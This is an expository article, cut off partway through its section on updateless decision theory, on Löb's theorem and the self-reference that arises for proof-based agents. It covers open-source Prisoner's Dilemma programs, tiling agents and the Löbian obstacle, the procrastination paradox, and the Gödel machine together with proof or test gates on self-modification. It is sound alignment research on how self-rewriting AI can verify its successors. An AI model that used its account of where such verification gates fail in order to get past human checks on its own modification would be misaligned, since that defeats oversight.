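# Self-referential reasoning in agents that prove theorems about themselves and each other

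## Programs, proofs and Löb's theorem

Some theories of rational choice model an agent as a computer program that decides by proving theorems. It searches for a proof that one action leads to a better result than the others, then takes that action. If the agent is part of the world it reasons about, some of the theorems it needs are about its own future behaviour, or that of other programs proving theorems about it. Logicians have studied this kind of self-reference since the 1930s. Most of what follows depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

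Löb's theorem says that a formal system can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. An agent that reasons by proof therefore cannot establish in general that its own proofs are reliable, but it can prove some statements that seem to have no support except their own proof.

### Agents inside the world they reason about

Standard decision theory places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. Alexei can hold the whole function in his head, work out what each input would produce and pick the best one. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than the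 environment, so she cannot hold a complete model of it, and she is made of the same stuff as everything around her. Her choice of action is another fact about that environment, and in principle she might deduce it before acting.

An *embedded agent*, like Emmy, is part of the world it reasons about, so facts about the world include facts about its own code. The best-known theory of an ideal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, covers only agents in Alexei's position. AIXI considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments contains it.

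Modelling Emmy's reasoning as a search for proofs isolates the problem of self-reference. Real reasoners have incomplete evidence, limited time and beliefs that come in degrees. In the model, the agent accepts a statement only once it has derived it from fixed axioms, and its world consists of deterministic programs, so any remaining difficulty must come from the self-reference. Researchers chose this extreme case of certainty because they can prove things about it. It doesn't describe human minds or present-day AI systems. *New report* (2015), in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem, gives a similar reason for MIRI's interest in this 1955 result from logic. It says the theorem shows the basic self-reference that arises when an algorithm counts its own output as part of the universe.

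In the simplest models, the agent and the world are both programs. Demski and Garrabrant write one program for the agent and one for the universe, and each can refer to the other's source code. The question "What will I do?" then becomes "What does this program return?", so the agent needs a formal system in which it can state and prove facts about programs.

### How arithmetic describes programs

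A *proof system*, S for short, is a fixed set of axioms and rules. The usual choice is *Peano Arithmetic* (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as a handful of axioms for zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, together with the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if zero has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. PA has one induction axiom for every property that a formula can express, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can check whether a given formula is one of them. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a machine can also check proofs.

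PA's language refers only to numbers, so programs and proofs have to be coded as numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering* assigns 1 to the symbol 0 and 5 to the equals sign, so the formula "0 = 0" becomes the sequence 1, 5, 1. Raising successive primes to these powers and multiplying turns the sequence into a single number: 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorisation, so the formula can be recovered from 2430 alone. A proof is a sequence of formulas and is numbered the same way. "The number x codes a proof of the formula with code y" can then be written as a long but fully explicit arithmetical statement about divisibility and exponents.

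Programs and their runs can be coded as numbers in the same way, because source code is a string of symbols and a run is a sequence of states. The statement "program A returns 1" becomes "there is a number that codes a run of A ending in 1". If A stops, PA can prove that it stops and what it returns, because checking a finite run is only calculation. If A runs forever, PA may be unable to prove that it does.

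A program can refer to itself by *quining*. It stores a template with a gap in it, together with an instruction to fill the gap with the template's own text, which produces the full source. Pasting the source code into itself fails because the text would have to contain a complete copy of itself plus something more. *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* (Bailitis, 2024) quotes the general result, Kleene's recursion theorem: for any computable way of turning programs into other programs, some program behaves exactly like its own transform. If the transformation writes a program's source, as data, into an agent's instructions, then the program that behaves like its own transform is an agent working on its own source code.

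Sentences of arithmetic can do the same, and the tool for this is the *diagonal lemma*. For any property A that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence D such that

⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The sign ⊢ means "S proves", and ⌜D⌝ is the code number of D. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* builds D in a few steps:

1. Putting a number into the gap of a formula is a mechanical operation, so arithmetic can describe it.
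2. Let B(x) be the formula "the result of putting x into the formula with code x has property A".
3. B(x) is itself a formula and has a code, say k.
4. Let D be B(k), that is, "the result of putting k into the formula with code k has property A".

The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D. So D holds exactly when D has property A, and PA can prove this. The lemma supplies two sentences that provably have the same truth value, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that the common description of D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property suggests too much. The proofs below use only the equivalence between the two sentences.

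### The box and its three rules

□p denotes the sentence of arithmetic "some number codes a proof of p in S". In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) describes ⊢ p as a remark about S from outside, and □p as a sentence that S itself can use as a line in a proof. An agent uses □p when it reasons about its own reasoning.

Löb isolated three facts about the box, now known as the *derivability conditions*. His theorem can be proved using only these conditions and the diagonal lemma.

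- **Necessitation.** If ⊢ p, then ⊢ □p. Whatever the system proves, it can also prove that it proves. A finished proof has a particular code number, and verifying that number is a calculation.
- **Distribution.** ⊢ □(p → q) → (□p → □q). The system can prove that its proofs chain together: put a proof of "if p then q" after a proof of p, add one line, and the result is a proof of q.
- **Internal necessitation.** ⊢ □p → □□p. This is the first condition again, except that the system now proves it as a general fact about its own proofs.

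Necessitation applies only to a p that the system has proved. It is easy to confuse with p → □p, "if p is true, then p is provable", which can fail because a true sentence may have no proof.

*Soundness* is the converse property, that everything the system proves is true. Inside the system, soundness for a sentence p is written □p → p. People who accept PA believe every instance of this, because they take its axioms to be true of the natural numbers and its rules to preserve truth. But □p → p does not follow from the three conditions.

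### The proof of Löb's theorem

The theorem states that if ⊢ □p → p, then ⊢ p. The proof below follows the one in Bailitis's thesis, which is close to Löb's own. S proves each line.

1. □p → p. This is the supposition.
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p). The diagonal lemma supplies such a sentence ψ, which amounts to "if I am provable, then p".
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)). Necessitation, applied to the left-to-right half of line 2.
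4. □ψ → □(□ψ → p). Distribution, from line 3.
5. □(□ψ → p) → (□□ψ → □p). Distribution again.
6. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p). From lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → □□ψ. Internal necessitation.
8. □ψ → □p. From lines 6 and 7.
9. □ψ → p. From lines 8 and 1.
10. ψ. From line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 2.
11. □ψ. Necessitation, from line 10.
12. p. From lines 9 and 11.

Lines 2 to 8 hold for any p. They show that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of p, which is unsurprising given how ψ was built. The supposition is used only at line 9, where it turns "p is provable" into "p". Line 9 is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ, and the rest follows.

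The argument closely resembles Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, the moon is made of cheese". Suppose the sentence is true. Then its "if" clause holds, so the moon is made of cheese. This reasoning establishes the conditional, so the sentence is true, and the moon is made of cheese. Löb himself pointed out that his proof generates paradoxes of this kind without using negation. If truth replaces provability in the proof, line 1 holds trivially, because p holds if p is true. The same steps would then prove everything, so arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, which is Tarski's theorem. Arithmetic can define provability, but the paradox does not arise there because line 1 does not hold automatically.

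The system also proves a version of Löb's theorem about itself, □(□p → p) → □p. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this formula first appeared as a principle of modal logic (the logic of operators such as "necessarily") in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics. It is now the characteristic axiom of GL, the provability logic named after Gödel and Löb.

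### Consistency, and two sentences about themselves

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which p is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which means that S has no proof of a contradiction. So by Löb's theorem, if S proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction. A consistent system with enough arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency.

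The result limits only what S can prove about itself, and people can often establish the consistency of S by other means. It also depends on how "provable" is written as a formula. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant that amounts to "there is a proof of p, and no proof of not-p with a smaller code". If the system is consistent, Rosser's formula picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one. Yet the system can prove its own "consistency" when the claim is phrased with Rosser's formula, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The argument above does not apply in this case because Rosser's formula does not satisfy the derivability conditions.

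The proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem uses a sentence G equivalent to its own unprovability: ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If S proved G, it would prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, and so contradict itself. If S is consistent, it therefore does not prove G, and since G is equivalent to its own unprovability, G is true.

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked about the opposite case, whether a sentence H equivalent to its own *provability* (⊢ H ↔ □H) is provable. The equivalence doesn't obviously settle this, since H could be true and provable or false and unprovable. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 with two artificial definitions of "provable", one that made such sentences provable and one that left them undecided. Löb settled the question for the standard definition. The right-to-left half of the equivalence, □H → H, is the hypothesis of his theorem, so S proves H.

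Both sentences have counterparts among programs. Let V be a program that searches all the proofs in S for a proof of "V runs forever" and stops if it finds one. V can refer to its own code by quining. If V found such a proof, it would stop, and S could also prove that it stops, so S would be inconsistent. Therefore, if S is consistent, V runs forever and S never proves that it does. Let W be the same program, except that it searches for a proof of "W stops". W does stop, though most people first guess that it runs forever. S can prove from the source code that if "W stops" is provable, then W stops. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves "W stops", and W eventually finds that proof.

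### What "if I prove it, it is true" costs

Löb's theorem is odd mostly because its hypothesis seems so modest. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this by using an unproved conjecture as p. Suppose p is "no odd number is the sum of its smaller divisors", and a mathematician has neither a proof nor a counterexample. It seems she can still say that if PA proves p, then p is true. This looks like a remark about PA that does nothing to settle the conjecture.

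If PA could prove her remark, however, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove p. The remark would settle the conjecture even though it seemed to have no bearing on odd numbers, and if some odd number is the sum of its smaller divisors, PA would have proved a falsehood. So PA can prove the remark only if it can already prove p. The mathematician may well be right to believe the remark, but she believes it because she takes PA's axioms to be true, and that belief is not among PA's theorems.

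PA cannot in general infer p from □p, because □p asserts only that some number codes a proof of p, and PA's axioms do not fully determine what the numbers are. The axioms also hold in *non-standard models*, structures that contain the ordinary numbers followed by further, "infinite" ones. In such a structure, an infinite element can satisfy the formula for "codes a proof of p" even when no ordinary number does. That element does not correspond to an actual proof, so there is no last line from which to read off p.

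### Games between programs that read each other's code

Löb's theorem enters game theory through the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **D** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Whatever the other player does, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other's by 2. If both defect, each gets 1, whereas each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is the only *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

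In an *open-source game*, each player submits a program that can read the other program's source code before it returns C or D. Levine traces the study of such games to Howard and to Moshe Tennenholtz. Critch describes a simple program from Tennenholtz's 2004 paper that cooperates if the opponent's source is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of it cooperate and earn 2 each. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched earns at most 1. The pair is therefore a *program equilibrium*, which is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of program instead of the choice of move. Mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome here, although it cannot be in the original game. Two programs that always defect are also a program equilibrium, since no program can earn more than 1 against a constant defector.

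Cooperation by matching source code fails if one program has an added comment or is translated from Python into C++, even though its behavior is unchanged. A more robust program would respond to its opponent's behavior. One candidate is FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays a copy of itself, each program's choice depends on a proof about the other's choice, so it is far from clear that either program will find a proof.

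### Self-trust and self-fulfilling proofs

An agent that plans to rely on its future proofs, or to hand a task to a successor with the same axioms, would like to have □p → p for every p before it knows which statements will come up. Löb's theorem rules this out if the agent's system S is consistent. S proves □p → p only when it also proves p, so if it proved the conditional for every p, it would prove ⊥. The agent can add □p → p as a new axiom for each p, but this gives it a stronger system with a new box of its own, and the theorem applies to that box too.

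The program W also satisfies □p → p, where p is "W stops", but for a different reason. The formula follows from W's source code, because W stops if it finds a proof that it stops. S can verify this line by line without assuming that its own theorems are true in general, so by Löb's theorem S proves "W stops", which is the statement W searches for a proof of. The same argument works whenever a proof of p would make p true and S can verify that it would. Two FairBots are a natural candidate, with the loop running through two programs instead of one.

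## Proving that a successor can be trusted

Suppose an agent with a long task wants to build a second program to carry on the work. This successor might be a new machine or the agent itself after an edit to its source code, and the logic is the same either way. Before switching the successor on, the agent looks for a proof that it will do no harm. Researchers call this the problem of *tiling agents* because they want a design that will approve another agent of the same design, which will approve another, as one tile repeats across a floor. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use the term more broadly in *Understanding Trust*, where a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them.

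Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem for agents that reason by proof in a 2013 paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They required that the agent not have to predict exactly what its successor will do, since there would be little point in building a successor whose every choice it could work out in advance. The proof therefore has to rest on how the successor chooses rather than on a list of its choices.

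### The Löbian obstacle

Let agent A take an action only when it has found a proof in S that the action is safe. A considers building B, which follows the same rule and uses the same S. Write Safe(a) for "action a is safe". A reads B's source code and tries to reason as follows, inside S:

1. If B does a, then □Safe(a). B acts only on a proof, and its source code shows this.
2. □Safe(a) → Safe(a). Whatever B proves safe is safe.
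3. If B does a, then Safe(a). From lines 1 and 2.

If A could prove line 3 for every action open to B, it could conclude that building B is safe. Line 1 is routine. Line 2 is the soundness of S for the sentence Safe(a), and A needs it for every action because it doesn't know which one B will choose. By Löb's theorem, S proves line 2 for a given action only if S already proves that the action is safe. A would therefore have to prove that every action open to B is safe, including those that B's own search for proofs is meant to rule out. If S is consistent and proves that one of these actions is unsafe, it cannot also prove that the action is safe, so A cannot complete the argument and does not build B, a problem known as the *Löbian obstacle*.

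*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a version with expected utility. The agent has a default action, and a component called the suggester may propose an alternative with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof before acting. Anyone who accepts the theorems of S can see that this agent does at least as well as its default, because it takes either the default or an action that S proves is no worse.

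That short argument is the designers' reason for switching the agent on. The agent cannot use it to justify a successor of the same design, since the argument relies on the soundness of S. If S proved the soundness that the agent needs here, Löb's theorem would yield the absurd result that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the successor's default, even though the designers chose that default for its safety.

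Adding the missing assumption as an axiom also fails. If the axiom covers the whole enlarged system, including the axiom itself, that system proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

### The chocolate problem

Slepnev's *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* reduces the problem to a program X that is asked either whether it wants chocolate or, given the source code of another program Y, whether it accepts Y as its successor. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that say yes, which in turn accept only programs that say yes, and so on. Otherwise, X is a *loser*. X can consult an oracle that answers whether PA proves a given sentence, so it doesn't matter how long a proof search would take.

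A program that takes the chocolate and refuses every successor is a winner, but it is useless. A program that accepts only exact copies of itself is also a winner, but it would reject a copy with one extra comment in the code. Programs that cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma only when the source code matches have the same problem.

A more natural rule is to accept Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner. If PA is sound, a program X with this rule really is a winner. To accept a copy of itself, though, X needs a proof in PA of "X is a winner", which amounts to this:

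X says yes to chocolate, and for every Y, □(Y is a winner) → Y is a winner.

If Y refuses chocolate, PA proves that Y is a loser, so the condition can hold for Y only if PA does not prove a certain falsehood, which means that PA is consistent. A proof that X is a winner would therefore give a proof in PA that PA is consistent. So X has to reject itself, even though it is a winner.

Slepnev next borrows an idea from programs that cooperate through Löb's theorem. Let X accept Y if and only if PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X now accepts itself, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program.

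1. If X accepts Y and X is a winner, then Y is a winner, by the definition of a winner. So PA proves p → (X is a winner → Y is a winner).
2. If PA proves p, it therefore also proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". That is exactly the condition on which X accepts Y. PA can verify this, so PA proves □p → p.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves p.

The argument doesn't depend on what Y does, so X accepts programs that refuse chocolate. The program W, which stops because it finds a proof that it stops, works the same way.

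### Giving the successor a weaker theory

The simplest way around the obstacle is to let the successor reason in a weaker system. Let S₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let S₁ be S₀ plus axioms stating that whatever S₀ proves is true, let S₂ extend S₁ in the same way, and so on. No system in this tower asserts its own soundness. An agent that uses S₇ can prove that a successor using S₆ is safe. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, such an agent can rewrite itself only seven times before it reaches S₀, where it can no longer use this argument to prove a successor safe.

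Starting higher in the tower only postpones the end. Logicians can extend the tower beyond all the finite levels to a level called ω, but an agent at level ω still has to choose some finite level for its successor, perhaps the millionth, and the levels fall from there. The successors can also prove fewer theorems. In a tower that starts from PA, the system S₁ proves Goodstein's theorem, but PA does not. The theorem says that certain sequences of whole numbers always return to zero, even though they grow enormously first.

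The obvious way to make the levels go up instead, with each system proving the soundness of the next, leads to inconsistency. It gives each Sₙ the axiom "whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true". Raising every index in an S₀ proof by one gives an S₁ proof, and S₀ can prove this. S₀ therefore proves that S₁ proves whatever S₀ does. By S₀'s axiom, whatever S₁ proves is true, so S₀ proves its own soundness and is inconsistent.

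Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found a way to block the shift. In one of their two constructions, the axiom of Sₙ reads "if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Sₙ₊₁ proves is true" (ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice). The condition can be checked by calculation for any particular n, so each system does prove that the next one is sound. Shifting every index would require S₀ to prove the condition for all n at once, which it does not do. In fact, S₀ proves that the condition fails for some n, and therefore that ZF is inconsistent. An agent that used S₀ could have an unlimited line of successors, but it would also accept a theorem that nearly every mathematician believes to be false.

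Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, called the two constructions clever but of "a nonstandard flavor". Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that avoids false theorems. Each system proves the next one sound, but only for claims that some condition holds at every time t, where a computation can check the condition for each t. The claim "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t" can have this form if the environment is computable. An agent using these systems can justify rewriting itself indefinitely, as long as it needs only guarantees of this kind.

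### Parametric polymorphism

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's other construction uses the same system for every generation. It adds a symbol κ to the language, which stands for a natural number that no axiom specifies, and it adds this axiom for every formula φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)).

Here □ means provability in the new system. If κ is positive and the system proves a claim about κ, then the same claim holds for κ − 1. Full soundness doesn't follow, because the system cannot prove that κ is positive.

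Induction on the value of κ shows that the new system is consistent. If κ is 0, the new axiom holds because its "if" clause is false. If all the axioms hold when κ is n, then everything the system proves also holds when κ is n, which is what the new axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So the axioms hold for every value of κ, and any theorem about κ is true of every natural number.

The chocolate problem shows why this helps. Say that a program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that refuses chocolate, and so on. Let X take the chocolate, and let it accept Y if and only if the new system proves "Y cannot lose within κ steps". To accept itself, X needs a proof that X cannot lose within κ steps. If κ is 0, X has no steps in which to lose. If κ is positive, X takes the chocolate, and every Y that X accepts comes with a proof that Y cannot lose within κ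 steps. By the axiom, Y cannot lose within κ − 1 steps, so X cannot lose within κ steps. The system proves both cases, so X accepts itself. Since the theorem holds for every value of κ, X is a winner.

The guarantee shrinks by one step each time it passes from child to parent, but the parent's own step makes up the difference. It is harder to say what κ means to an agent. A designer outside the system can see that κ may be arbitrarily large, but the agent has to plan with κ as its horizon, knowing only that κ is a whole number, possibly zero. Few people would propose this as a realistic account of belief, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered it as a technical demonstration that a system can approve agents as strong as itself.

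### Comparing the successor with its parent

Slepnev's own solution stays within PA. X takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if PA proves that, for every n, if X cannot lose in n steps, then neither can Y. A step is again a generation of successors, not a unit of computing time. X trivially accepts itself, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner.

If PA is sound, induction on the number of steps shows that X is a winner. X takes the chocolate, so it cannot lose in one step. No program that X accepts can lose in one step either, so X cannot lose in two. Then no program that X accepts can lose in two steps, so X cannot lose in three, and so on. The failure of Slepnev's earlier rule does not recur, because if X accepts Y and X cannot lose in n + 1 steps, it follows only that Y cannot lose in n. Löb's theorem would apply only if the two numbers were the same.

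Wei Dai suggested an alternative rule: X accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. A copy of X passes this test too, and no chain of successors can contain a program that X would reject. The two rules are not equivalent, since Slepnev found a program that his rule accepts and Dai's rejects.

With either rule, X proves only that Y is no worse than X by some standard. It never proves that X itself is a winner. The argument that X was good to begin with is made outside PA and assumes that PA is sound. The rules can also keep X from improving its logic. Let Y be a version of Slepnev's X that looks for proofs in ZFC. PA cannot rule out that ZFC is inconsistent while PA itself is consistent. In that case Y would accept every program and so lose in two steps, while X would not. X therefore rejects Y, although most mathematicians would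 regard the change as an upgrade.

### Proving that a proof will exist

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, returned to the chocolate problem with a different definition of a good program. Instead of requiring every later successor to take the chocolate, Payor requires every successor to come with a proof that it is good in this same sense:

G(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate, and for every Y that X accepts, □G(Y).

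G appears on both sides of the equation, but on the right only inside the box, so the diagonal lemma supplies such a formula. Löb's theorem makes all the solutions provably equivalent, as a commenter realised after worrying that the equation might have many solutions and that programs using different ones would reject each other.

Payor's program takes the chocolate and accepts Y if and only if □G(Y). To accept itself, it needs a proof that it satisfies G. Substituting its acceptance rule into the second half of G's definition gives "for every Y, if □G(Y), then □G(Y)", which is a tautology. S therefore proves that the program satisfies G, and the program accepts itself. Under the older definition, the corresponding line was "if S proves that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner", which S could not prove.

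The program has proved that its successors will come with proofs, but not that those proofs are correct. Someone outside the system who assumes S is sound can conclude that they are correct, one successor at a time. The first successor comes with a proof that it satisfies G, so it does satisfy G. It therefore takes the chocolate, and its own successors come with proofs.

Payor's program accepts every successor that the older rule accepts, and it accepts a program that uses the older rule. It rejects a program whose rule is to accept Y whenever it can prove that a proof of G(Y) exists. Accepting this program would require S to prove □□G(Y) → □G(Y), which is another instance of soundness, for the sentence □G(Y).

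The post describes the method as brittle and credits the idea to a comment from 13 years earlier. The method works because the successor also searches for proofs, which leaves room for one more box just before the search begins. Payor guesses that the underlying problem is that one proof of fixed length cannot show that future proofs of every length can be trusted, though it can do so for a successor whose proofs have a fixed maximum length, if the parent is able to produce a long enough proof.

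### The procrastination paradox

It is tempting to think of the obstacle as a defect in logic and of more self-trust as the cure. An example that Fallenstein and Soares discuss suggests otherwise. An agent wants a certain button to get pressed, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it finds itself in the same situation at the next step. Suppose its system somehow lets it rely on all of its own future proofs. It can then reason as follows:

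1. If I wait, then at the next step I will either press the button or have a proof that it will get pressed anyway.
2. My proofs are correct.
3. So the button will get pressed if I wait, and I may as well wait.

The same argument applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button, even though at every step it has a proof that the button will get pressed. This is called the *procrastination paradox*.

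An agent that uses plain ZFC cannot use line 2, so it cannot justify waiting and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle solves the paradox in ZFC, and that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The constructions above differ on this test. With a descending chain of theories, an agent that starts at S₇ can delay pressing the button for seven steps, but the agent at S₀ can't delay any further and presses it. Fallenstein's endless sequence handles only claims about every time, so it doesn't cover "the button gets pressed at some time", which asserts that a suitable time exists. Under parametric polymorphism, the agent would have to prove that the button gets pressed now or within κ further steps, and waiting doesn't meet this requirement because κ may be 0.

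Payor's method suits a goal that the agent has to meet at every step, such as taking the chocolate, but it needs more care for a goal that the agent has to achieve only once. The corresponding definition, with "or" in place of "and", would be "I press the button now, or I will have a proof at the next step that this same condition holds". Call this condition F. The situation is the same at every step, so F is equivalent to "I press, or □F". S therefore proves □F → F, and by Löb's theorem it proves F, whether or not the button is ever pressed. An agent that only has to satisfy F can put off pressing the button forever.

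In the procrastination paradox, the agent proves the false sentence "the button will get pressed". A system that proves one falsehood about its own future is a poor basis for other decisions. Fallenstein and Soares report that the problem reappears in almost the same form in a system that uses probabilities in an attempt to avoid the obstacle. A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, an Alignment Forum post, finds this paradox about infinitely many steps hard to take seriously, because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such situations seem so unlikely. The objection has some merit, because if the agent valued an early press even slightly more than a late one, waiting one step and then pressing would be worse than pressing at once.

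### Believing in soundness from outside the logic

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* (Rogers 2021) argues that an artificial agent could believe its logic is sound without proving it, as people who use PA do. The formulas of a logic mean nothing until someone interprets them, and soundness is a claim about the interpretation. A chess program that lacks the rule for castling, for example, can follow its own rules of inference perfectly and still reach false conclusions about the game. No logic can guarantee its own fit with the world, so every reasoner has to assume that fit and revise the assumption when experience contradicts it. On Rogers's view, an agent that holds this belief outside its logic L avoids the obstacle, because it will accept a proof in L from any source, including a subordinate with more computing power.

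Abram Demski, a co-author of *Embedded Agency*, replied in the comments by asking what such an agent would do differently. If the belief has no effect on its decisions, the agent still refuses to build its successor. If the belief does affect its decisions, the agent is in effect using a stronger logic, L plus "L is sound". That logic is consistent if L is sound, and it lets the agent trust others who use only L. But a copy of the agent uses the stronger logic, and the agent cannot establish that this logic is sound. The agent could try the belief "L, together with this very belief, is sound", but Löb's theorem applies directly to that belief.

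Rogers answered that the subordinate's beliefs don't matter, because it only has to deliver valid proofs in L. This arrangement is workable, and Weaver had proposed a similar one in 2013, in which the second agent can think but not act, perhaps because it may rewrite only certain parts of the source code. But a parent that receives a finished proof can check it line by line without having to trust the program that found it, so the arrangement doesn't address the obstacle, which arises when a successor will act on proofs its parent never sees. Demski objected that a successor confined to proofs in L would be less capable than a parent that also believes L is sound, which is the descending chain again.

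Demski later admitted to having been too stubborn about a definition of trust that makes the obstacle unavoidable. This seems fair, since the theorem does not rule out reasonably relying on one's own logic. But Demski's original question still needs an answer, because Rogers's post does not describe an agent whose own rule for acting leads it to hand control to an equal.

### The Gödel machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, the best-known design for a program that rewrites itself only after finding a proof that it should. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes its initial software as a problem solver and a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now would bring more utility than continuing to search. Once a checker has validated such a proof, the new program takes control. It may rewrite everything,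 including the proof searcher, except the interface with the hardware.

Schmidhuber's claim that each such rewrite is "globally optimal" follows from the theorem the machine must prove. The value of continuing to search includes the chance of finding any other rewrite later, so a switch that beats continuing also beats waiting for a better one. The claim assumes the machine's axioms are sound.

The machine itself cannot prove that assumption, and Fallenstein and Soares show that this causes two problems. First, if the new program is another Gödel machine with the same axioms, the old one runs into the Löbian obstacle when it tries to show that the new one's future rewrites will be good. Second, the old machine must show that switching to the new program is better than continuing to search. An inconsistent system proves everything, so if the machine's axioms were inconsistent, continuing to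 search might lead it to adopt any program, including, by luck, the best one. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is strictly better.

Even with sound axioms, a proof requirement has another drawback. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study *gates*, programs that always stop and either accept or reject a proposal to replace one program with another. In their simplest case, a program scores 1 if it stops with output 1, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no gate can accept all the improvements and nothing else. The proof starts from a program that scores 0 and uses the recursion theorem to build a candidate that runs the gate on the proposal to replace that program with the candidate itself. The candidate outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects, so the gate either accepts a candidate that also scores 0 or rejects one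 that scores 1.

Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to Rice's theorem, the classical result that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. They also show that an apparently easier task is impossible. No program that always stops can take the code of an arbitrary generator of proposals and reliably return one improvement whenever the generator offers any. Letting a gate make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time doesn't help either.

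A machine that changes its program only after proving that the change is an improvement, like the Gödel machine, never makes a bad change if its axioms are sound, but it also misses infinitely many good ones. A program can list every replacement that has such a proof, but no program can list every real improvement, because confirming one may require confirming that the old program runs forever and so scores 0. If only finitely many improvements lacked proofs, adding them to the list of provable ones would produce a complete list of improvements, which is impossible.

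Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests where Schmidhuber's design requires a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of coding agents that modify themselves. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), it raised its score from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also lets the evaluators change during the search. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) require statistical evidence for each change. If their tests are valid, the probability of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement stays below a level that the user sets.

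Moser and colleagues also prove that if every test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite, a program can try them all and find an improvement whenever there is one, as measured by those tests. But a series of such improvements can make a program worse, even without self-reference or an adversary. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so it scores 0. Each update makes one task fast and breaks another. After five updates the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from ten to five. A longer time limit would expose the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with a larger budget from time to time.

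## Proving what one's own action will lead to

Even an agent that never builds a successor has to choose its own next action. To compare its options, it must work out what would happen if it took each one, including those it will not take. An embedded agent runs fixed source code, so it can take only one of them, and it may be able to prove which. Its proofs about the other actions can then lead it to a worse choice, even though every proof is valid.

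### The decision procedure

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), for situations where the world depends on what an agent's algorithm returns and not only on what the agent physically causes. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, gave a version based on proofs, developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent is a program A inside a world program U, and A can read the source code of both. Without its safeguards, the procedure has two steps:

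1. For each action a, search for a proof in S of a sentence of the form "if A does a, then U returns u", where u is a payoff.
2. Take the action with the highest proved payoff.

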